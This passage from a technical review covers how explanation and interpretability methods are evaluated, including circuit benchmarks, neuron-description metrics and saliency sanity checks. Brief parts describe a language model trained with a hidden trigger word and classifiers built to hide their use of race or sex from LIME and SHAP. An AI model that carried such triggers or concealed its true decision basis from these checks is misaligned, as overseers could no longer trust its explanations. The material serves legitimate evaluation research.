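Correlation causes the same difficulty in a linear model. Let f = 2a + b, where a and b are equal in all the data and average 0. For an input where both are 1, replacing each feature with 0 separately gives contributions of 2 for a and 1 for b. But anyone who knows a also knows b, and can work out that f is 3. A Shapley value that accounts for this correlation gives each feature 1.5. The contributions of 2 and 1 suit someone who plans to change a alone, while the equal contributions suit someone who wants to know which features carry information about the output. A tester has to choose between these two answers before using either as the oracle.

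### Networks that run a known program

An explanation of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, may be a circuit, meaning the set of components that carry out a task. A compiler called Tracr translates short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known from the start. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled networks. These networks are unusual in that most of their weights are 0. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they also often have more layers than they need and much larger internal representations than ordinary transformers.

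*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a second approach, training a more conventional network to follow a chosen program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers this way in *InterpBench*. They used interchange interventions, which means running the network on one input while copying in part of its activity from a run on another.

Suppose the program computes t = 3x and then outputs t + 2. For x = 1, the output is 5. For x = 4, t is 12, and inserting this value into the first run should change the output to 14. Training rewards the network if copying the activity of the component assigned to t has the same effect. An unassigned component could also be performing part of the computation, so Gupta and colleagues also copy the activity of unassigned components and penalise any change in the output.

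The researchers trained their 16 main networks until both checks succeeded every time on held-out data. The guarantee covers only inputs like those used in training, and unassigned components may still add a constant amount to the output. Knowing the circuits let the researchers settle a comparison that earlier work had left unclear. ACDC, a circuit-finding method, was more accurate than one version of a rival method, subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004).

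Known circuits can also serve as positive controls for circuit metrics. *MIB* (2025) proposes two metrics, both based on a curve that plots a circuit's performance, as a fraction of the full network's, against the circuit's size. The first is the area under the curve, and the second is the area between the curve and 1, the full network's level. A circuit that leaves out harmful components may outperform the full network and so score better than the oracle on the first metric. The second metric penalises any difference from the full network, so it is a better measure of faithfulness.

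*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) takes the opposite approach and extracts readable programs from specially designed transformers after training. One program correctly counts seven occurrences of a symbol but can't output the answer because seven isn't one of its available labels. The program is still an exact explanation of the model because it reproduces the model's mistake.

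### What a box around the dog shows

Ordinary photographs have no oracle explanation, but many have a box that an annotator drew around the object. A box around a dog, like words that people marked in a text, can test only plausibility, because the classifier may have used the grass around the dog instead.

Lee and colleagues created both situations by placing shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95 per cent of a convolutional network's attribution on the object. When some objects appeared mostly on particular backgrounds, that share fell to 53 per cent, while average test accuracy rose from 86 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the second network had learned to rely on the background. An evaluator who scored the attributions against the box would rate the second set much worse, although it may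 describe its network equally well.

### Searching for the highest score

Without an oracle, evaluators can still find out how high a metric's score can go. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched for the rationale with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Their local search starts from ten random rationales, tries small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve the score. They compared it with random search, which draws many random rationales and keeps the best. They gave each method about 1,000 model runs per explanation.

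The table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for a BERT classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last column is for a classifier that was also trained on texts with missing words.

| Method | Ordinary classifier | Trained with missing words |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

LIME's score of 52.0 is well below what was possible. The best score also fell by 25 points when the classifier had been trained on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues argue that it is easier to push a classifier to extreme confidence with texts unlike its training data. Some of the highest scores on the ordinary classifier may therefore belong to uninformative explanations that exploit this effect, though the drop could also occur because the two classifiers rely on different words.

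A change to the toy model f = 4a + 2b + c + 0d shows how this can happen. Suppose d was 1 in all the training data, and the model happens to output 0 whenever d is 0. Removing d first gives drops of 7, 7 and 7, for a score of 7, while the order a, b, c, d still scores 5.67. A search would therefore put d first, although d explains none of the differences between real inputs.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether the best-scoring explanations are true. They searched for orders of a film review's words that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. A 19-word review has about 120 quadrillion possible orders, so they built the order one word at a time and kept the 100 best partial orders at each step. The resulting orders had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random orders.

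They then gave reviews random labels, planted text that revealed the new label, and trained classifiers on the altered reviews. The table shows what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top.

| Planted text | Search | LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, in both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| A sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
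| A sentence, in the positive class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Changes to common words, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The search was the outright best in only one of the four rows, so a higher score on the metric did not reliably mean a better match with the planted words. Some of the misses may not be errors, because a classifier can recognise "A total waste of time" from the word "waste" alone, and a correct explanation would then leave out the other words.

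The search's orders still scored best after Zhou and Shah added noise to the ranks, so they found little sign that it exploited quirks of the classifier. They recommend using the search to produce explanations, but a good score on the same metric is then no longer evidence that an explanation is good. The search also only estimates the highest possible score, since it can miss the best explanation. Hase and colleagues could check every possible rationale only for texts of about ten words or fewer.

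### AXE and the case against ideal explanations

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should not compare explanations with an ideal one. Real models don't come with an ideal explanation, and benchmarks that use a linear model's weights as the ideal apply the same one to every input. Metrics that check only the order of features also treat very different models alike, since weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same order as 0.99 and 0.98.

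These are fair criticisms of how benchmarks use weights, but they don't rule out oracles. Unlike a feature's weight, its contribution changes with the input. A metric that compares sizes as well as order would also distinguish the two models.

Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features named by an explanation predict the model's output:

1. For each example, take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
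2. Find the k examples in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the example from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report the share of examples for which the prediction is right.

AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, so it avoids strange images and texts. Rawal and colleagues tested it on ten models that decide by race or sex but mislead LIME or SHAP into naming a harmless feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones for all ten models. A metric that disturbs the important features did so for seven, and one that disturbs the unimportant features did so for three. The test depends on knowing that each model uses only the protected attribute, so the main evidence for AXE comes from oracle explanations.

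A copied feature is a harder test for AXE. If a model decides only by race, and postcode matches race exactly in the data, an explanation that names postcode gets the same AXE score as one that names race, because both features pick out neighbours with the same outputs. AXE would then miss the kind of concealment it was designed to expose. This happens because AXE uses only real inputs, on which a model that uses race and one that uses postcode behave identically.

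AXE can also reward explanations that name only irrelevant features. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and ten features that the model ignores and that are unrelated to its output. For any one of these features, an example's neighbours give the right prediction about half the time, so choosing a feature at random scores about 50 per cent. But an adversary can pick, for each example, a feature whose neighbours happen to be right. If the ten features behave like independent coin flips, at least one works with probability 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent, so these uninformative explanations get a nearly perfect score.

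AXE is therefore better described as a test of prediction than of faithfulness. It is useful for finding features that carry information about the output, as long as nobody chose the explanation to maximise the AXE score.

### From small models to trained networks

Results on constructed models may not carry over to ordinary ones. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this concern about compiled transformers, and Lee and colleagues provide direct evidence by running the same tests on hand-built and trained networks. In a task where some features cancel the effect of others, LIME with a penalty that favours few features had about half the error of integrated gradients on the hand-built network (0.092 against 0.175), but almost twice the error on the trained one (0.113 against 0.060). They suggest that the hand-built network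 concentrates the cancellation in a few units, where gradients drop to zero, while training spreads it out. The trained network was also imperfect, so its right answer is less certain.

In another test, they trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Removing one word at a time put 8 per cent of the attribution on the trigger in the first version and 100 per cent in the second, which responded to the trigger more reliably. Although the scores differed, five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both versions.

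Zhang and colleagues use their hand-set network only to reject methods. If a method is supposed to work for any convolutional network, a single failure disproves that claim, but working on one network is only weak evidence for it. The same reasoning applies to metrics, as long as the constructed model is of a kind the metric is meant for.

Testers can narrow the gap by planting features in the kind of network they intend to study. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train models that are guaranteed to use certain features and check that their chosen attribution methods find those features. Testers can check a metric the same way, using the planted feature as the positive control and a random area of the same size and shape as the negative control.

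## Descriptions of neurons that are too broad or too narrow

Wrong descriptions of neurons are often nearly right. If a neuron fires only on dogs, the label "animal" is partly correct, but someone relying on it would wrongly expect the neuron to fire on a photograph of a horse. A sound metric should score the correct description above slightly broader and narrower ones, which is harder than scoring it above a random one.

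### How a description gets its score

Evaluators compare the neuron's activations on n inputs with a label for each input, which is 1 if the input contains the described concept and 0 if it doesn't. The labels can come from an annotated dataset, human raters or another model. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 existing evaluation methods into this form, although the methods look very different.

Some metrics need a yes-or-no activation, so the evaluator sets a threshold and counts the neuron as active on, say, the top 5 per cent of inputs. Let A be the number of inputs on which the neuron is active, C the number that contain the concept, and B the number for which both are true. Then

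recall = B / A

precision = B / C

IoU = B / (A + C − B)

IoU stands for intersection over union. A related metric, F1, is 2B / (A + C), which equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. (Some authors treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as its detector, which swaps the names "recall" and "precision".)

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the formulas with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the correct description.

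| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score, and precision does the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores the correct description, "pet", above all the others. The weakness of recall affects most human studies, which show raters the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so a description as vague as "a picture of something" could get a perfect score.

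### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that work without knowing which concepts are broader or narrower than others. Both start from the labels of a correct description and alter them at random:

- Missing labels: each 1 becomes 0 with probability 1/2. About half of the labels remain, as if the description were too narrow.
- Extra labels: each 0 becomes 1 with probability C / (n − C). There are n − C zeros, so this adds C labels on average and doubles the total, as if the description were too broad.

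Let s be the metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let c′ be the altered version of the correct labels c. For a neuron k with activations aₖ, the change in score is

Δs(k) = E[s(aₖ, c′) − s(aₖ, c)]

where E is the average over random alterations. The result of the test is the share of neurons for which Δs(k) is below −0.001. The size of the fall beyond that doesn't matter. A metric passes if this share exceeds 90 per cent in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated "ideal" neurons whose activations match the labels exactly. The real ones came from eight sets of units in image and language models.

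The table shows 12 of the 18 metrics. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the description agree. AUC is the probability that an input that activates the neuron has a higher label than one that doesn't, counting ties as half. Inverse AUC is the probability that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it. Mean activation difference (MAD) is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. AUPRC averages precision over different levels of recall. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting each list's mean.

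| Metric | Missing labels, real (%) | Missing labels, ideal (%) | Extra labels, real (%) | Extra labels, ideal (%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | no |
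| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | no |
| MAD | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | no |

None of the six metrics left out of the table passed both tests, though Oikarinen and colleagues call two of them borderline.

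The output neurons of a network that classifies scenes are an exception to the averages. When labels were missing, IoU and F1 fell for only 57 per cent of these neurons, while correlation fell for 99 per cent. The cause may be the threshold for counting a neuron as active, which IoU and F1 need but correlation does not. Suppose 100 images contain the concept, but the threshold counts the neuron as active on only five of them, so IoU is 5/100. If removing half the labels leaves three on active images, IoU rises to 3/52. If it leaves two, IoU falls to 2/53. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly used one random alteration per neuron, so with a threshold this strict, whether the score fell would be close to chance.

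Nobody knows the correct descriptions of hidden neurons, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU, which probably gives IoU an advantage on those neurons. The results for output neurons and ideal neurons don't have this problem.

Because real concepts are not random subsets of one another, Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. All five passing metrics stayed above 90 per cent. AUC still failed, although its score fell for 52 per cent of neurons, up from 17 per cent. This improvement may be because a real category one level up has far more than twice as many labels, which would make the difference easier to detect.

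### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Suppose 10 of 100,000 inputs contain a concept, and an ideal neuron is active on exactly those 10. The extra-labels test adds about 10 wrong labels. The neuron and the description still agree on 99,990 inputs, so accuracy falls by only 0.0001, but IoU falls by half, from 10/10 to 10/20.

Doubling the labels of an ideal neuron lowers accuracy by C/n, which is smaller for rarer concepts. IoU always falls by half, because n does not appear in its formula. The table gives the average drop that Oikarinen and colleagues measured in simulations, with correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

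| Share of inputs with the concept | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0844 | 0.1667 | 0.5000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0077 | 0.1483 | 0.5001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.1465 | 0.4997 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1461 | 0.4970 |

MAD has the opposite problem with missing labels. If five of the 10 labels are removed, the neuron's average activation on the labelled inputs is still 1. The five unlabelled positives join the 99,990 other inputs and raise the average there from 0 to 0.00005. MAD therefore barely changes, although the description now covers only half of the inputs that activate the neuron.

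Results on real neurons fit this diagnosis. AUC detected extra labels for all the concept neurons of one network tested on bird photographs, where every concept occurs in at least 5 per cent of images. It detected them for 44 per cent of the output neurons of GPT-2 small, each of which predicts one particular word or word fragment. Researchers train the features of sparse autoencoders to be inactive on most inputs, so rare activation is normal for them.

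### Top-and-random samples

Labelling every input is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it costs about $600 for one description of one neuron, with three raters per image. Many evaluators instead use a small sample, half from the inputs that activate the neuron most and half chosen at random. OpenAI researchers scored descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons this way in 2023.

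Such a sample rarely contains the inputs that would show that a description is too broad. Suppose a concept occurs in 200 of 100,000 inputs and the neuron is active on exactly those. As in the tests above, the sample has 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. The extra-labels test wrongly labels 200 of the other 99,800 inputs as containing the concept. None of these 200 can be among the 25 top inputs, and each random input has a 0.2 per cent chance of being one of them. About 95 per cent of samples therefore contain no wrong labels, and in those the broad description gets the same score as the correct one.

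Larger samples help only a little. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes language-model features in a structured notation, generally uses 50 activating and 50 random examples per feature. For a concept as rare as the one above, 90 per cent of such samples would contain none of the wrong labels.

Uneven sampling does not distort the score on average if the evaluator corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* favours images for which the neuron's activation and an automatic guess at whether the concept is present are both informative. It then weights each image by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an image with 100 times the usual chance counts a hundredth as much. This method estimates the correlation over all inputs, and it needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same error.

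Rater mistakes are another obstacle with rare concepts. The raters in that study were wrong 13 per cent of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of those 100 and wrongly mark 1,287 others. The researchers therefore combine several ratings using Bayes' rule. Starting from a 1 per cent chance that the concept is present, one "yes" raises the probability to 6 per cent, while three out of three "yes" ratings raise it to 75 per cent.

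### Neurons whose function is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether metrics can be used to pick the right description from a list, using neurons whose function is known, such as a classifier's output neuron for the class "lizard". They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. AUPRC is 1 if every correct pairing ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 for guessing.

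The first column of figures shows averages over ten combinations of model, dataset and label source. The other two columns are for one ImageNet classifier. The second uses its 1,000 classes, and the third adds 400 broader categories, both as candidate descriptions and as neurons.

| Metric | Average | ImageNet classes | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
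| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| MAD | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

When the candidates are only the original classes, every metric in the table looks nearly perfect. Most of the wrong candidates are unrelated to the neuron, so even recall is enough to rule them out. When the list also includes broader categories, recall drops from 0.999 to 0.083, while correlation drops only to 0.940. How well a metric seems to work therefore depends heavily on which wrong candidates the test includes.

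Precision scores almost as well as IoU here even though it fails the missing-labels test, so the two kinds of test evidently measure different things. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden neurons, which most need descriptions.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant added to a neuron's activations, a flaw that neither the label tests nor these averages show. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, cosine similarity's score on this test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric's score changed. The next layer could cancel such a constant, so it gives no information about the neuron's function. Correlation is the safer choice because it subtracts the mean, which removes the constant.

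### CoSy's random control

Some evaluators generate new inputs from the description instead of labelling existing ones. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this for image models:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures.
2. Record the neuron's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations using inverse AUC (which the paper simply calls AUC) and a version of MAD measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

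A check of the procedure compared the correct class name with a randomly chosen one for 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for the random ones. MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the correct names and close to 0 for the random ones.

Both metrics fail the missing-labels test despite these very large gaps. A random class name is usually far from correct, like "submarine" for a neuron that responds to coffee mugs. But suppose a neuron responds equally to all pets, and 10 of 1,000 control photographs show pets. Generated pictures of dogs activate the neuron more than the other 990 controls do, and so do generated pictures of pets in general, so "dog" and "pet" both get an AUC of 0.99.

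The random control supports only the claim that CoSy can detect descriptions unrelated to the neuron, which is weaker than Kopf and colleagues' conclusion that their checks guarantee a reliable evaluation. Detecting such descriptions is still useful, since one description method, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 on hidden neurons, not far from the scores of random names. The image generator may be partly responsible, because MILAN produces phrases such as "white areas" that are hard to draw.

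Oikarinen and colleagues partly defend the choice of metrics. Some control photographs contain the concept but are not labelled with it, and a metric that ignores missing labels avoids penalising a correct description for them. They propose adding a second measurement that does detect narrow descriptions, for example by combining precision on generated inputs with recall on real ones.

Generated inputs are better at exposing broad descriptions. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model feature that responds to having something "under one's belt" but is described as "belt". Sentences about belts, generated from the description, fail to activate it strongly. The paper also found that a high simulation score did not protect against descriptions that are too narrow. Strong activations on texts without the described concept were, if anything, more of a problem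 among the tenth of features with the best simulation scores than among features in general.

### Shuffled descriptions in language models

A shuffled control gives each feature a description written for another feature. This keeps the style and length of real descriptions, which an invented random phrase might not. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applied this control to neurons of GPT-2 XL, using CoSy's metrics with generated text in place of images. PRISM writes five descriptions per neuron, to cover neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and reports the best and average scores.

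| Descriptions | AUC, best of five | AUC, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Shuffled | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Choosing the best of five shuffled descriptions raises the random score from 0.52 to 0.65, the same as the average for real descriptions. A method that gets five attempts should therefore be compared with the best of five shuffled descriptions, not with 0.5.

The difficulty of a shuffled control depends on which descriptions the tester swaps in. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model pick the one correct description of a feature from a list of candidates, ten in its standard version. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, but if the nine wrong candidates concern unrelated subjects, the model could pick the correct description even if it is vague. Including a broader and a narrower version of the correct description among the wrong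 candidates would make the test harder.

Scores for single features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, which should not affect the scores. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. For simulation, in which a language model predicts activations from the description, the share was 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on another. For fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked words in a text fit the description, it was only 0.24 and 0.27. But when they drew a new sample of activating texts, the share for simulation fell to about zero on both models. A single description's score can therefore depend more on the wording or the sample than on the feature.

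In some datasets, a scorer could do well without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. Texts that did not activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marked words, compared with 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the website stores only the verdicts.

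The language models did not necessarily use the same shortcut as the counting rule. When Chen made the patterns of marks match across both kinds of text, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but the accuracy of the one original scorer still available changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no evidence that the shortcuts had caused features or autoencoders to be ranked in the wrong order.

Chen proposes that a scorer must beat all rules that ignore the description, but must not beat them when given a shuffled description. A commercial model called Jev easily met the second requirement on OpenAI's top-and-random samples for 400 neurons, where its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.197 using real descriptions and 0.017 using shuffled ones. But the files list the five most activating texts first, and predicting high activation for every word in those five gave a correlation of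 0.227. Predictions based only on each text's average activation reached 0.288. A broad description that identifies the subject of the top texts could therefore beat a shuffled one by a wide margin without revealing which words activate the neuron.

Chen then built fairer samples for 49 features of GPT-2 small by cutting passages at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. Jev scored 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and most of the 0.331 came from distinguishing words within a passage. This control keeps the model fixed, so it doesn't explain why features of untrained networks got description scores close to those of trained networks in other studies that Chen cites.

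## Controls that change the model instead of the explanation

As another control, testers can keep the explanation method and replace the trained model with an untrained one. If the explanations barely change, the method can't be describing what the trained model learned. If a metric gives high scores to explanations of both models, a high score isn't evidence that an explanation describes something a model learned.

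### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two such tests for image attributions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The weight test works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
3. Continue downwards until every weight is random, recomputing the attribution at each stage.
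4. Measure how similar each new attribution is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The label test requires a second network:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images.
2. Train a network of the same design until it gets more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. It can only do this by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images.
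3. Compare its attributions for a set of test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Both tests examine an explanation method, not a metric. In the toy model, the gradient is the list of coefficients (4, 2, 1, 0). Replacing the coefficients with random ones changes the gradient, so it passes the weight test. A method that returned the input values would give (1, 1, 1, 1) whatever the coefficients were, so it would fail.

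The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backprop's maps stayed the same in the weight test no matter how many layers were randomized. In the label test they changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that guided backprop is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

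With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because the method multiplies a gradient-based term by the input. Suppose an attribution multiplies each pixel's value by +1 or −1, and randomising the network redraws the signs. The absolute scores equal the pixel values before and after randomisation, so their correlation is 1, while the correlation between the signed scores averages 0. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients without the multiplication. On images, removing it roughly halved the similarity that remained after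 randomisation.

On text, they found little similarity with or without the multiplication, and concluded that attributions are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. But they used a different similarity measure for each kind of data. They also report signed rank correlations, which were close to zero for both text and images, so part of the difference may come from the choice of measure.

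### Similarity measures that reward noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), favours noisy attributions. It compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B with means μ_A and μ_B, variances σ²_A and σ²_B, and covariance σ_AB,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ²_A + μ²_B + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ²_A + σ²_B + C₂)

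where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first fraction can't exceed 1. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is 0, so SSIM is at most

C₂/(σ²_A + σ²_B + C₂)

With C₂ = 0.001 and variances of 0.05, that is about 0.01. Low similarity is a good result in the weight test, so unrelated noise scores almost perfectly even though it describes neither network. Stassin and colleagues' random maps scored well for the same reason. Gradients of deep networks also vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel, which may partly explain why they do well on this test.

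*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of this objection and uses two other measures, including the rank correlation of absolute scores. This solves only part of the problem, since unrelated maps also have a rank correlation near zero.

Other measures can understate how much an explanation changes when the model is randomised. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in heatmap. After full randomisation, the top tenth of patches in the new and original heatmaps overlapped by only 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Yet the two heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

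This is likely when the maps are smooth and have no negative scores. If two unrelated maps both have mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). When s is a fifth of m, the similarity is about 1/1.04, or 0.96.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for the attribution method SplitLRP. When the last three layers of a network were randomized, the rank correlation with the original attributions was about 1.00, while SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. The method therefore appears to ignore those layers when judged by rank correlation but to respond to them when judged by SSIM.

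### What random top layers leave intact

Binder and colleagues also object that a correct explanation should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. When only the top layers are random, the network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. Suppose φ depends on inputs a, b and c but not on d. Then the output cannot depend on d for any choice of g, so a correct attribution gives d a score of 0 before and after randomisation.

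Some networks have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. In one of these, ResNet-34, randomising a single late layer left the raw class scores strongly correlated with the originals. The attributions barely changed either, which was appropriate because the model's output had barely changed.

Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, one with activations ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weak group about a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it. So regions that strongly activate the trained layers will usually still dominate the explanation after randomisation.

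These arguments show that a larger change doesn't mean a better explanation. They are a weaker defense of guided backprop, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its explanations didn't change even when every weight was random.

Binder and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backprop beat gradients on this test. But the metric averages scores over patches, which may favour smooth maps. They compared only real attribution methods, and an edge map might have done equally well.

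They recommend using the weight test only to establish whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, not to rank methods that pass.

### When the task hides the difference

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that ordinary image collections make the weight test misleading. A handwritten digit is often the only thing in its image, so a random network's attribution may highlight it, as a trained network's should. The two maps then look alike even if the method responds to the weights. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

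They therefore designed tasks for which the maps from the trained and random networks should differ. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell intact digits from damaged ones. Guided backprop now gave clearly different maps for the two networks.

In another experiment, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by whichever object belonged to a fixed group of five classes. The trained network was about 77 per cent accurate. For the espresso and baboon, gradients and guided backprop highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both objects when applied to a random one.

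The evidence consists of example heatmaps, but it refutes the claim that guided backprop never depends on the model. It doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs of a single object, where a network that had learned nothing could produce much the same map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed weight test may be too easy to pass to help choose between methods.

### Two repairs to the weight test

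*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. The smoothed version averages each attribution over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises layers from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the original signal.

The other version abandons similarity. It randomises the whole network and computes

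score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution's scores. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should be more disordered. Noise and edge maps should both score about 0, because their entropy doesn't depend on the network.

The smoothed version modestly reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The entropy version changed the rankings more, placing guided backprop above plain gradients. It also ranked random attributions lower than the original test did, but still above GradCAM or SmoothGrad in some settings.

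Hedström and colleagues then assessed all three versions with MetaQuantus. The table averages their results over four groups of attribution methods.

| Data and network | Original | Smoothed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

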